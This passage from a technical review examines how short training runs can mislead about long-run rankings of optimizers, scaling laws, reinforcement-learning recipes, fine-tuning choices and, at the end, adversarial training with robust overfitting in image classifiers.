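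A lead can also shrink without later reversing. *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) reports an example from a 130-million-parameter Mamba-2 model, which uses recurrent layers instead of attention. Applying Muon to one group of the model's matrices gave a lead over AdamW that narrowed as training continued. The researchers extended both runs to 50 billion tokens, or about 19x, to see whether AdamW would catch up. Muon was ahead at every checkpoint and finished with a loss of 2.8853, against 2.9027 for AdamW. There was only one run per optimizer, with all other settings fixed. The gap would narrow in the same way if AdamW always needed a constant multiple of Muon's tokens to reach a given loss, because both loss curves flatten.

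### Kaplan and Chinchilla

The best-known dispute over a fitted exponent was about how fast model size should grow with compute. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a scaling law in 2020, and Hoffmann and colleagues published the Chinchilla law in 2022. Both teams used smaller runs to work out how to divide a compute budget C between parameters and tokens. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so if the best number of each grows as a power of C, the two exponents add up to 1.

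| Law | Best model size | Best number of tokens | With 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | C^0.73 | C^0.27 | 29 times the parameters, 3.5 times the tokens |
| Chinchilla | About C^0.5 | About C^0.5 | 10 times the parameters, 10 times the tokens |

Developers who followed the Kaplan law built very large models and trained them on relatively little text. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a smaller model trained on more text did better with the same compute. They suspected that Kaplan and colleagues erred by using the same learning-rate schedule length for runs of every length, which made training on fewer tokens look worse than it was.

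In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian and colleagues later reproduced the Kaplan result and corrected its causes one by one. Kaplan and colleagues had left the network's final layer out of their compute count, used a warmup that was too long for small models, and not adjusted the optimizer's settings to model size. Correcting these three points made the exponent agree with Chinchilla's. Matching the learning-rate decay to the length of the run was not essential.

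*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion without training any language models. It uses the Chinchilla law to simulate the losses of 20 models, from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, about the range that Kaplan and colleagues used. It counts parameters as they did, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary. A power law fitted to these simulated losses has an exponent close to 0.73, even though the losses were generated from the Chinchilla law.

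The counting method matters because vocabulary parameters make up most of a very small model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a four-layer network with 128 features per layer has about 6.4 million vocabulary parameters and only 0.8 million others. A 24-layer network with 2,048 features per layer has about 100 million vocabulary parameters and 1.2 billion others. The larger network has about 180 times as many parameters in total, but about 1,500 times as many without the vocabulary. Leaving out the vocabulary therefore makes the best model size seem to grow much faster with compute than it really does.

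Researchers now generally accept that parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion to minimize loss for a given amount of training compute. The usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is a convention, and the best ratio can differ. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimated a best ratio of 9.6 for Adam and 7.4 for Muon on one collection of web text. An optimizer that learns faster from each token gains less from additional tokens, so it does better with a somewhat larger model.

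### The forecast that Muon will fall behind

The prediction by Wen and colleagues that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and 1x comes from two fitted formulas:

AdamW: L = 1.7324 + 21.43 / N^0.1555 + 276.4 / D^0.2804

Muon: L = 1.8063 + 32.75 / N^0.1864 + 59.02 / D^0.2074

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The formulas give these losses:

| Parameters | Chinchilla multiple | AdamW | Muon | Muon's lead |
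|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion | 1x | 2.902 | 2.886 | 0.016 |
| 7 billion | 1x | 2.571 | 2.573 | −0.002 |
| 7 billion | 8x | 2.479 | 2.472 | 0.007 |

The predicted gap of 0.002 is smaller than either formula's typical error on the runs used to fit it (0.003 for AdamW and 0.005 for Muon). Errors are normally larger outside the fitted range, and 7 billion parameters is nearly six times as large as the largest model that Wen and colleagues trained. The formulas also put Muon ahead again at 8x. They therefore support predicting that the two optimizers will be close at 7 billion parameters, but not which will be ahead.

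The forecast is based on the measured decline in Muon's advantage, to about 1.1 times in tokens at 1.2 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues argue that this decline comes from the choice of settings. They used the same model shapes as Wen and colleagues, from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and trained each on 20 tokens per parameter. They tuned every optimizer thoroughly on the smallest model, then compared rules for transferring the settings to the larger ones.

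The best rule covers both the learning rate and weight decay. The learning rate follows maximal update parameterization, a theory that sets a rate for each kind of layer so that one step changes the layer's outputs by about the same amount at any width. For Muon, this means leaving the rate of the inner matrices unchanged as the network widens, if those matrices keep the same proportions. Weight decay, measured as the fraction of each parameter removed per step, is inversely proportional to the width.

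With this rule, Muon, Soap and Shampoo (the method on which Soap builds) kept a compute advantage of about 1.4 times at all four sizes. With unchanged settings, the advantage quickly disappeared. When Qiu and colleagues reduced both Muon's learning rate and its weight decay in proportion to the width, which works well for AdamW, the advantage at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1 times, close to what Wen and colleagues measured at 1.2 billion.

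The agreement does not prove that Wen and colleagues had the wrong settings, since they extrapolated theirs from searches at several sizes instead of following a width rule. The studies also used different batch sizes, 130,000 tokens in one and at least 400,000 in the other. But Qiu and colleagues checked their settings on the larger models and found that doubling or halving the learning rate or weight decay gave equal or worse results for all four optimizers.

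Small tuning errors can account for a large difference in estimated compute advantage because loss falls slowly with compute. Qiu and colleagues note that the exponent relating the two may be as low as 0.05, in which case a 2% change in loss corresponds to a 40% change in compute. A 1.1-fold and a 1.4-fold advantage would then differ by a little over 1% in loss.

### Muon in larger models

Developers have since used Muon to train models far larger than 7 billion parameters. The best known, Kimi K2, has about a trillion parameters and was trained with a variant of the optimizer. Its success shows that Muon works at that scale, but nobody has published a matching AdamW run, so we don't know whether AdamW would have done worse.

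Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA do provide a comparison in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026). They trained two mixture-of-experts models with both optimizers. One had 30 billion parameters, with 3 billion active per token, and trained on 3 trillion tokens. The other had 72 billion parameters, with 8 billion active, and trained on 1 trillion tokens. Counting only active parameters, these runs reached about 50x and 6x.

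Muon had the lower training loss in both cases. The benchmark results were less uniform:

| Benchmark group | 30 billion: AdamW | 30 billion: Muon | 72 billion: AdamW | 72 billion: Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 73.38 | 73.71 | 74.59 | 74.89 |
| Programming | 62.22 | 62.23 | 58.97 | 63.48 |
| Mathematics | 79.65 | 82.52 | 84.04 | 80.79 |
| Common sense | 81.89 | 82.38 | 82.66 | 83.31 |

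Both optimizers used the same batch size on the smaller model, but Muon's was twice as large as AdamW's on the larger one. Khona and colleagues scaled Muon's updates to the typical size of AdamW's instead of searching for a separate learning rate. Qiu and colleagues consider this shortcut incorrect when the model's width changes. Better tuning might therefore improve Muon's results further.

These runs are evidence against the idea that Muon falls behind in large models, but they do not directly test the forecast. Wen and colleagues made that forecast for an ordinary dense model at 1x, which is not equivalent to a mixture-of-experts model with 3 or 8 billion active parameters. A direct test would compare the two optimizers on dense 7-billion-parameter models trained on about 140 billion tokens, with both optimizers tuned at that size. Detecting a true gap of 0.002 would still take many repeated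 runs.

Khona and colleagues also found a failure that extrapolating a small model's final losses would not have predicted. The standard version of Soap updates its rescaling matrices only occasionally and without the newest gradient. With very large batches, this caused oscillations and spikes in the loss. The oscillations died down and training recovered in a 621-million-parameter model, but training diverged in a dense model with 8 billion parameters. Updating the matrices at every step with the current gradient solved the problem, and an improved version of Soap then stayed slightly ahead of Muon for most of a run with a 30-billion-parameter model.

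### Sharing parameters between optimizers

A more general weakness of the Muon forecast is that each optimizer has its own five coefficients. Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, tested how well such fits determine the coefficients. They did more than 250 training runs with five optimizers, using models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters and 30 to 200 tokens per parameter. They then refitted the formula repeatedly, leaving out one run each time. The table gives some of the coefficients and their standard deviations across these fits.

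| Optimizer | Floor | Numerator of the data term | Exponent of the data term |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.11 ± 0.03 | 1,084 ± 453 | 0.38 ± 0.04 |
| Muon | 1.90 ± 0.01 | 110 ± 80 | 0.27 ± 0.03 |
| Shampoo | 2.00 ± 0.07 | 96 ± 973 | 0.27 ± 0.08 |
| Soap | 2.00 ± 0.23 | 75 ± 83 | 0.26 ± 0.08 |

The predicted losses barely changed from fit to fit within the tested range, because errors in the numerator and the exponent offset each other. Outside that range, the errors no longer offset each other. An uncertainty of 0.08 in an exponent is several times the exponent differences that moved the crossing by orders of magnitude in the worked example. An uncertainty of 0.23 in a floor is about twenty times the difference in floors that removed the crossing.

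The two studies' separate fits imply different winners if parameters and data were unlimited. Muon's floor is 0.07 above AdamW's in Wen and colleagues' fits, which favors AdamW, but 0.21 below it in Volkova and colleagues' fits. The studies used different models and texts, which could explain the difference, but it is more likely that neither set of runs can determine the floors.

Volkova and colleagues propose using one set of coefficients for all optimizers, fitted to AdamW, and giving every other optimizer just two numbers of its own:

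L = A / (ρN · N)^α + B / (ρD · D)^β + E

An optimizer with a ρD of 2 learns as much from each token as AdamW does from two. A ρN above 1 has the same effect as enlarging the model. In practice ρN was always close to 1, so the optimizers differed mainly in how efficiently they used data.

| Optimizer | OLMo-style models: ρN | OLMo-style models: ρD | LLaMA-style models: ρN | LLaMA-style models: ρD |
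|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 0.96 | 2.08 | 1.02 | 1.41 |
| Scion | 0.95 | 1.99 | 0.95 | 1.73 |
| Shampoo | 0.95 | 1.55 | 0.99 | 1.16 |
| Soap | 0.95 | 2.57 | 0.98 | 1.75 |

The shared formula fits the measured losses less closely than separate formulas do, but it predicts the losses of larger models better. Volkova and colleagues fitted both kinds to models below 1 billion parameters and predicted the losses at 1.5 billion. For every optimizer, the shared formula's squared error was less than half that of the separate formula.

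Sharing also limits which reversals the formula can predict. If ρN is 1, the curves never cross, and ρD is the token multiplier at every training length. AdamW can overtake Muon only if Muon's ρN is below 1, and only late in training. With the exponents that Volkova and colleagues fitted to AdamW (0.49 for model size and 0.38 for data), the OLMo-style values imply that the curves cross when the data term has shrunk to about 8% of the size term. For a 1-billion-parameter model, that takes about 5 trillion tokens, or 250x. Changing Muon's ρN from 0.96 to 0.97, which is within its margin of error, doubles the number of tokens needed. The LLaMA-style values imply that Muon always stays ahead.

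The formula cannot describe ADANA, whose token multiplier over AdamW kept growing with training length. Everett and Qiu point out that such growth could come from a larger exponent, a lower floor or both, and a formula with a shared exponent and floor allows neither. They therefore shared only the exponent for model size between optimizers. Fewer coefficients make a forecast more stable, but a team that wants to forecast reversals has to let the coefficients that cause them differ between optimizers.

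### Whether the optimizer changes the exponent

Using one data exponent for all optimizers is safe only if their true exponents are equal, and theoretical results conflict on whether they are. Volkova and colleagues analyse a simplified problem, a bowl-shaped loss with no noise, in which accelerated gradient descent has a larger exponent than plain gradient descent. They reconcile this with their shared-exponent formula by assuming that the simplified loss and the real one are on different scales.

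Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, also found that exponents differ between optimizers, this time for model size. They trained linear models on random features, with inputs that varied mainly in a few directions, as language does. The exponent was about 0.12 for gradient descent, 0.16 for a stand-in for AdamW and 0.31 for a stand-in for Muon. Gradient descent mostly learns the directions with the largest variation, while Muon-like updates also learn the weaker ones. However, the iterative methods all stopped after 2,000 steps, so some of the difference may reflect unfinished training. Ramani and Jain acknowledge that their model does not explain why Wen and colleagues saw Muon's advantage decline with size.

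Lee, Basil and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling*, distinguish two exponents. The first describes how fast the loss falls during a single run, and the second describes how fast the best achievable loss falls as the dataset grows, with the learning rate and batch size tuned for each dataset size. They trained a small model of a language model's output layer with seven optimizers, including SGD, Adam and Muon. The single-run exponent depended on the optimizer, but the dataset-size exponent was consistent with 1/3 for all seven.

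If real language models behaved this way, extrapolating the loss curves of individual runs would predict crossings that disappear after retuning. Two tuned methods with equal exponents and floors could never change order. ADANA's growing advantage over AdamW, which persisted after retuning, is evidence that full language models are less simple. However, Everett and Qiu kept the batch size fixed, unlike Lee and colleagues.

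### Linking model size and data

The shape of the formula can also cause errors. The Chinchilla law adds a term for model size to a term for data, so it predicts that extra tokens lower the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this assumption on a public collection of 404 runs and found that increasing model size and data together lowered the loss by more than the sum of the separate gains. The Chinchilla law was accurate for runs that balanced model size and data, but wrong by up to several percent for large models trained on little text and for small models trained on a lot, which is the case that matters for long-horizon reversals.

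Kaplan and colleagues' formula did link the two quantities:

L = [(Nc / N)^(αN/αD) + Dc / D]^αD

Nc and Dc are constants. But this formula also ties together the rates at which the two terms shrink. Videau and colleagues keep Chinchilla's independent exponents and add one outer exponent, k:

L = (A / N^α + B / D^β)^k + E

With k = 1, the formula is the Chinchilla law. When k is below 1, extra data helps larger models more than smaller ones. Ajroldi and colleagues fitted the formula to their own runs and estimated k at about 0.41, close to the values that Videau and colleagues had found. The formula also predicted the losses of their 1.7-billion-parameter model better than the Chinchilla law did.

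If two methods share every coefficient except B and β, the outer exponent does not change the crossing formula, because raising both sides to the same power preserves their order. The exponent can still change the forecast, because including it in the fit changes the estimates of B and β.

Videau and colleagues measured how far each formula's predictions were from the true losses, on the public collection and on 134 runs of their own. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the loss.

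| Runs used for fitting | Predicted runs | Chinchilla law: public runs | New formula: public runs | Chinchilla law: own runs | New formula: own runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | More tokens | 1.98% | 0.88% | 1.44% | 0.58% |
| Full grid | More tokens and larger models | 2.46% | 2.31% | 5.17% | 0.70% |
| Cheapest runs only | More tokens | 3.29% | 1.35% | 3.63% | 0.55% |
| Cheapest runs only | More tokens and larger models | 9.82% | 1.51% | 14.63% | 1.15% |

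The runs that use the least compute are those that train small models for many different lengths or train models of many sizes briefly. In the public collection, these runs took about a tenth of the compute of the full grid. The additive law fails badly when it is fitted only to these runs, because nearly all of them are unbalanced.

The new formula's errors are still large compared with the differences between good methods. At a loss of 3, an error of 0.58% is about 0.017, while Wen and colleagues' forecast concerned a gap of 0.002. Errors that affect both methods equally cancel in a comparison, so the difference between two predicted losses may be more accurate than either loss. Nobody has measured how often the new formula predicts the right winner. In *DataDecide*, the older formulas did no better at this than ranking the small models.

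## Reversals after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers fine-tune most language models, which means training them further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as instructions with good answers. Many then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and each update makes successful attempts more likely. As in pretraining, a long reinforcement-learning run can reverse the ranking from a short one. The best model at the end of one stage can also fall behind after the next.

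### Ceilings and speed in reinforcement learning

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) compares reinforcement learning methods using more than 400,000 GPU-hours of compute. Most of the runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 48 problems, and a program checked the final results. Every 100 steps, the team measured the pass rate (the share of correct answers) on 1,000 held-out problems. Checking answers with a program leaves little room for the reversals that an imperfect reward can cause.

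A pass rate cannot exceed 1, so Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve instead of a power law:

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours, and R0 is the rate at the start. A is the ceiling, which the pass rate approaches as compute grows. Cmid is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. A method with a low Cmid improves quickly but can still have a low ceiling.

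In this example with invented numbers, methods X and Y both have R0 = 0.2 and B = 1. X has a ceiling of 0.52 and a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours, and Y has a ceiling of 0.61 and a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Method X | Method Y | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.31 | 0.28 | X |
| 1,000 | 0.36 | 0.34 | X |
| 5,000 | 0.47 | 0.49 | Y |
| 10,000 | 0.49 | 0.54 | Y |

With B = 1, the crossing has a simple formula. If gX and gY are the total gains, A − R0, and mX and mY are the midpoints, the curves cross at

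C* = (gX · mY − gY · mX) / (gY − gX)

Here that is (0.32 × 2,000 − 0.41 × 1,000) / 0.09, or about 2,600 GPU-hours.

Khatri and colleagues trained their final recipe three times and estimated a ceiling's margin of error at 0.02. An error of that size in Y's ceiling would move the crossing to between 1,900 and 3,600 GPU-hours. That shift is much smaller than noise can cause when two pretraining curves are nearly parallel. The forecast is less reliable when the ceilings are close. If Y's ceiling were 0.54, the crossing would be at 15,000 GPU-hours, and an error of 0.02 could mean that the curves never cross.

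### Which choices moved the ceiling

Numerical precision had one of the largest effects. The software that generates the answers and the software that trains the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the update depends on the ratio of those probabilities. When Khatri and colleagues calculated the model's final layer with 32-bit numbers, which reduces the mismatch, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

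The choice of loss function also mattered, with CISPO and GSPO reaching much higher ceilings than the commonly used DAPO. A model's parameters have usually changed by the time it trains on an answer it wrote, so the loss has to limit the influence of tokens whose probability has shifted a lot. With DAPO, the model stops learning from a token once its probability has moved too far in the direction of the update. CISPO, a newer loss, caps the token's weight but still lets the model learn from it. GSPO applies its limit to whole answers.

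Other choices, such as how to average the loss over answers, how to scale the rewards, and whether to penalize long answers, mainly changed the speed of training. Sending each new version of the parameters immediately to the processors that generate answers, even in the middle of an answer, sped up training considerably and changed the ceiling only slightly.

Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe they call ScaleRL. They then undid one choice at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. The ceilings all agreed within the margin of error, even without 32-bit precision or CISPO. The large gains in the first experiments therefore depended on the rest of the recipe. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026), which uses the same equation to aid interpretation rather than as a universal law, lists precision and loss design among the choices that more directly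 affect efficiency. This classification fits the later experiments better than the earlier ones.

Tuning explains some of the difference between loss functions. DAPO's performance ceiling rose and then fell as the researchers raised the threshold at which it stops learning from a token, while CISPO performed about equally well with limits of 4, 5 and 8. A badly chosen threshold can make DAPO level off early and look permanently worse than CISPO, but with careful tuning their ceilings can be similar.

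Longer answers and larger batches were clearer examples of changes that made training start more slowly but finish better. The table gives the fitted values for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Recipe | Ceiling | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, with answers of up to about 14,000 tokens and 768 answers per step | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Answers of up to about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |
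| 2,048 answers per step | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |

These values imply that the version with longer answers takes the lead between about 28,000 and 50,000 GPU-hours, depending on the starting pass rate, for any rate from 0 to 0.4. A direct comparison at 16,000 GPU-hours would therefore have favoured the shorter limit.

### How well early fits predicted longer runs

Khatri and colleagues fitted curves to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of their stable runs, and the curves closely matched the results up to 16,000. For their longest run, a fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours predicted the next 50,000 well and gave a pass-rate ceiling of 0.645. A power law fitted to the same data gave a ceiling of 1.0, but the pass rate levelled off near 0.65.

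These tests only doubled the length of a run. The first comparisons of individual choices were much shorter, at 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, because some variants became unstable beyond that. The curve fits exclude roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the pass rate rises too quickly to fit. With a measurement about every 150 GPU-hours, each fit uses only 13 to 17 points. The ceiling of 0.52 without 32-bit precision is therefore a long extrapolation.

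An unstable method may never get near its fitted ceiling. The basic method broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when the length limit was cutting off more than 10% of its answers. Performance then fell and typically did not recover without intervention. Adding 32-bit precision delayed the breakdown to about 6,000 GPU-hours, and switching to CISPO delayed it to about 7,000. The fitted curve can only rise, so it cannot predict this kind of reversal.

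Runs with small batches kept improving on the held-out problems after they had stopped improving on outside benchmarks, so someone who looked only at the held-out problems would have noticed the disadvantage of small batches later.

### The best fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning

Separate teams often handle fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the fine-tuning team may give the reinforcement learning team its highest-scoring model. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested this practice on mathematics in experiments that took over a million GPU-hours. They fine-tuned models with 8 and 12 billion parameters on different selections of worked solutions, for different numbers of epochs, and then gave each model the same reinforcement learning.

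The Spearman correlation between scores before and after reinforcement learning was 0.69 to 0.78. If the scores follow a bell curve, as assumed earlier, this means that between 21% and 25% of pairs changed order. Fine-tuning for eight epochs on the same examples gave a better score than fine-tuning for two, but a visibly worse score after reinforcement learning. Training on the shortest solutions also raised scores quickly but left less room for improvement later.

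A better predictor was pass@64, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning of this kind can only reinforce a correct answer if the model sometimes produces one. If a model gives c correct answers in n attempts at a problem, the estimated chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

If a model solves a problem in 4 of 256 attempts, its pass@1 on that problem is 1.6% but its pass@64 is 69%. Such a problem adds little to the ordinary score, although the model has a good chance of learning to solve it. Kang and colleagues found that pass@64 correlated with the final scores at 0.92 to 0.98, which implies that only 6% to 12% of pairs reversed.

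Loss on held-out worked solutions predicted the final order almost as well as pass@64 when the models had trained on the same kind of data. This loss rose when a model overfitted, even while the model's benchmark score was still improving. It could not be compared across datasets, because each had its own held-out examples. All these experiments used mathematics problems and one reinforcement-learning algorithm, so pass@64 may predict less well for other tasks or algorithms.

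### Pretraining for longer and fine-tuning worse

A model that trains on more text can also end up worse after fine-tuning. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a public model with about a billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 150x. But after fine-tuning on instructions, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint was up to 3% worse at following instructions than the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint, and about 2% worse on science questions. They call this catastrophic overtraining.

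The checkpoints came from a single run, so they also differed in their learning rates. Springer and colleagues removed this difference by giving each run its own complete learning-rate schedule. They trained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned the 30-million-parameter models on six datasets, choosing the best fine-tuning learning rate for each model. Beyond a certain point, more pretraining worsened the fine-tuned models' results on the fine-tuning task itself for two datasets, and their predictions of ordinary web text for four. Retuning the learning rate therefore prevented some of the damage, but not all of it.

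They trace the problem to growing sensitivity. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters, models with more pretraining lost more of what they had learned. They explain this with a two-layer linear network that learns features one at a time, strongest first. If the network has d inputs and the noise has variance γ², learning a feature of strength σ changes the loss after the noise by approximately

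2dγ²σ − σ²

The first term is the extra damage from noise, and the second is the improvement from learning the feature. Suppose that 2dγ² is 0.1. Learning a feature of strength 0.5 then lowers the loss by 0.25 and adds 0.05 of damage, so it is worth learning. Learning a feature of strength 0.05 lowers the loss by only 0.0025 and adds 0.005 of damage, so the disturbed network ends up worse. Late in training, only weak features like this remain to be learned. Fine-tuning is less random than noise, but Springer and colleagues found the same growth in sensitivity when they fine-tuned at a fixed learning rate.

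Catastrophic overtraining was not observed in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 21 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount for a model of this size, so the problem could still appear in longer runs.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, measured how the onset of plasticity loss changes with model size. They trained models with 5 to 314 million parameters, not counting the vocabulary, on repeated cycles of eight languages, with 5 billion tokens per language. After each cycle, they trained a copy on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its loss fell. The 5-million-parameter model learned Vietnamese more slowly after every additional cycle, whereas the 83-million-parameter model began to slow only after seven cycles, or 280 billion tokens, which is about 170 times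 the compute-optimal amount under the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

The number of tokens before the decline grew more slowly than model size. If this trend continued, larger models would start to lose their ability to adapt after more tokens in total but at lower Chinchilla multiples. The largest of these models is far smaller than those developers deploy, so the onset for a model with billions of parameters is uncertain.

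### Pretraining without a cooldown

A cooldown lowers the pretraining loss, but it may leave a model that is harder to fine-tune. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) compared a constant learning rate with linear, cosine and warmup-stable-decay schedules. They searched for the best fine-tuning learning rate for each pretrained model. Some models also had mid-training, an extra stage on higher-quality data before fine-tuning, with either a constant or a falling learning rate.

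The table compares the constant rate with the best result from any schedule with a decay. Scores are differences in percentage points on groups of benchmarks.

| Parameters | Training | Loss before fine-tuning | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Pretraining only | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion | Pretraining only | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion | With mid-training | +0.062 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
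| 8 billion | With mid-training | +0.102 | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion | 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1 billion | 2 trillion tokens, with mid-training | +0.055 | −0.3 | +1.4 |

The constant rate was worse before fine-tuning and better after it in all six settings. The smallest gain, 0.3 points, could easily be noise, but six results in the same direction are more convincing. All schedules used the same peak rate, so retuning it for each schedule could change the size of the gaps.

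These results seem to conflict with those of Qi and colleagues, whose unfinished checkpoint did much worse than a complete run after further training on worked problems. But Qi and colleagues stopped a long schedule partway and tested mathematics, whereas Yano and colleagues planned constant-rate runs and tested mostly general knowledge and instruction following. Skipping the cooldown may therefore help with some kinds of fine-tuning and hurt with others.

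Yano and colleagues attribute the advantage to lower sharpness. They measured sharpness by adding up the curvature of the loss over all parameters. Models with a cooldown ended in regions two to three times as sharp, where a small change to the parameters raises the loss more. Across the schedules they tested at 1 billion parameters, the correlation between sharpness and performance after fine-tuning was −0.71, but that figure comes from only a few models.

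The noisy quadratic suggests why a falling learning rate η allows sharpness to rise. If the curvature is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots and moves training farther from the minimum. A high rate therefore keeps training out of very sharp regions, and halving the rate doubles the maximum stable curvature. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports that sharpness rose during the pretraining of five language models and attributes catastrophic overtraining to this rise. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) also supports the link. It reports that models pretrained with higher peak rates and shorter cooldowns forgot less when they learned a new task, even when these settings made the pretraining loss worse.

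A falling learning rate cannot be the whole explanation, because Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues kept the rate constant after each warmup and their models still became slower to adapt.

Weight decay can produce the same kind of reversal. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model to 7x with three strengths of weight decay. The usual λ of 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss (2.6088, compared with 2.6208 for 0.3 and 2.7064 for 1.0), but after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, both stronger settings beat it, and 0.3 did best. At 1x, a λ of 1.0 was best after fine-tuning for all four models tested, while the best λ for pretraining loss ranged from 0.5 to 1.0. The best λ thus fell with longer training on both measures, but the λ with the lowest pretraining loss was too low for fine-tuning in four of the five cases.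 Han and colleagues caution that lower pretraining loss may matter more for very large models or much longer runs.

### Optimizers in distillation

Optimizer rankings from pretraining may not hold in later stages either. In distillation, a smaller student model learns to match the probabilities that a larger teacher gives to every possible next token. Ghita and Desai (2026), in *Do Pretraining Optimizer Gains Transfer to KL Distillation?*, compared six optimizers on four pairs of Qwen models, with students of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The students had already finished pretraining and instruction tuning. For each token, the loss was

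KL = Σ q · log(q / p)

where q is the teacher's probability for a possible next token, p is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The loss is zero when the two match exactly.

Full runs lasted 1,683 steps, slightly more than three epochs, and the researchers repeated each one with three seeds. With the 0.6-billion-parameter student, two optimizers were ahead of AdamW after about one epoch, but neither was still ahead at the end. One was AdaGrad, which divides each parameter's gradient by the square root of the sum of all its past squared gradients. The other was a simplified version of Shampoo that rescales only one side of each matrix.

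This reversal did not appear with the larger students, where AdamW was ahead at the end of every epoch. The matrix methods also did not keep the advantage they have in pretraining. Soap came close to AdamW in some cases but never overtook it with the 4- and 14-billion-parameter students, and it took roughly two to three times as long to train on the Qwen3 models. Muon was about level with AdamW on the smallest student and behind it at 4 and 14 billion parameters. The simplified Shampoo beat a second variant with the smallest student but lost to it with the 4-billion-parameter student.

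Some of these results may be specific to the setup. No run had a cooldown, but AdaGrad and both versions of Shampoo take smaller steps as their sums of past gradients grow, so they have a gradual decay that AdamW lacks. A cooldown for every optimizer could change the final order. Ghita and Desai also applied Muon to the vocabulary parameters, which is not standard. They did not test students pretrained with each of the optimizers, so the experiment cannot show whether a model pretrained with Muon would also do better with Muon in distillation.

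## Safety methods compared on small budgets

Researchers also use short runs to choose between safety methods. They judge these by measures other than loss, such as how often a classifier withstands a manipulated image or how often a language model picks a harmful action. Such measures can get worse while the loss is still improving, so whether a method appears to work can depend on the length of the run.

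### Adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often too small for people to notice, that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. Adversarial training, a standard defence for image classifiers, trains the network on such inputs. For each image x with the correct label y, the software looks for the change δ that raises the loss most, and then updates the parameters w to lower the loss on the changed image:

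minimize over w: the sum over all images of max loss(x + δ, y), with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

In most of the experiments below, ε is 8/255 of the brightness range. The usual search method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes several small steps that each increase the loss. Robust error is the share of test images that the network gets wrong under such an attack.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked robust error through long training runs. In a 200-epoch run on CIFAR-10, robust error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first learning-rate drop at epoch 100, then rose to 51.4%. They call this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried.

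| Dataset | Robust error: lowest | Robust error: final | Ordinary error: at the lowest point | Ordinary error: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet (ε = 4/255) | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

On the first three datasets, error on unaltered images fell slightly while robust error rose, so someone who tracked only accuracy on unaltered images would have seen no reason to stop training.

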